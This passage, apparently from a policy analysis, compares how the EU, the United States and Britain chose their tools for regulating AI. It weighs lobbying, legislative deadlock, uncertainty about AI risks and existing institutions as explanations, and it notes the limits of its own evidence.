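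Mistral was also negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The overlap justifies the question but does not prove that Microsoft directed the campaign.

France, Germany and Italy lost on their main demand, since the Act has binding rules for models, though lobbying probably made those rules lighter. Mensch later called the final text "perfectly manageable" for his company.

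#### Lobbying in Washington and London

The American and British evidence is thinner and more mixed. Industry groups opposed Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, but he used it. Sam Altman publicly asked the Senate to license the most capable models, but Congress did not do so. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Sunak that Britain could lead a summit on AI governance, and he announced one the next month. They may well have influenced his choice of a summit, although a House of Lords committee had suggested one in 2018.

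A clearer case of companies affecting a government's plans came in May 2026. Trump had invited technology executives to watch him sign a voluntary order on AI and cybersecurity, but the plan collapsed after a few last-minute calls, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that a top adviser and some technology executives had opposed the order, and that Trump had not really wanted to regulate AI. He signed an order 12 days later.

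### Legislating before the risks are understood

In October 2023, Sunak's first reason for not rushing to regulate AI was "a point of principle", a presumption in favour of innovation. He then cited the government's limited understanding of AI. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), Oxford researcher Brent Mittelstadt replied the same day that this was "overly bleak" and ignored years of research on how AI works and how to reduce its risks.

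Sunak's worry still had a basis. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a "pacing problem", in which companies innovate faster than governments can make rules. They add that legislators find it hard to turn their aims into technical requirements. They propose that, instead of waiting, governments set the outcomes they want and require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a scheme could cover.

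All three governments faced the same uncertainty but responded differently. The EU passed broad duties and left the details to a code, the United States demanded information, and Britain hired people to run tests. Uncertainty helps explain the form of each tool, but it does not explain why only the EU legislated, or why Britain's inaction continued long after the institute had begun testing models.

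### Which combination fits best

Although no single explanation fits all three governments, each used the tool that was easiest to use in 2023. EU lawmakers amended a bill they already had. Biden used a law from 1950 because Congress was unlikely to give him a new one. Sunak kept the existing regulators and turned a taskforce, modelled on the one that had bought Covid vaccines, into an institute.

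The EU legislated mainly because it already had a bill in progress and Parliament insisted on keeping models in it. The United States relied on executive action mainly because Congress could not agree and the president wanted to act anyway. British ministers had a real choice, so their preference for light regulation and foreign investment must explain what they did. Brexit made that preference easier to act on and gave the Conservatives a way to present it. Lobbying and uncertainty influenced the content of the rules more than whether there would be a law.

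The conclusions about the EU and the United States are fairly secure, because the sequence of events is public and participants described their constraints at the time. The conclusion about the UK is less secure, because ministers' public reasons may not have been their real ones and Labour has never fully explained its delay. The effect of lobbying is the most uncertain, because nobody can observe what France would have done without Mistral.

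Three cases are also too few to distinguish between six explanations, and they are not independent, because the governments watched one another and dealt with the same companies. Even *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, which compares eight jurisdictions, warns that its sample is not representative. Changes within a single country help a little. Britain changed its governing party and still passed no law, and Republicans won full control in Washington without ending the deadlock. This suggests that the obstacles did not depend only on which party was in power.
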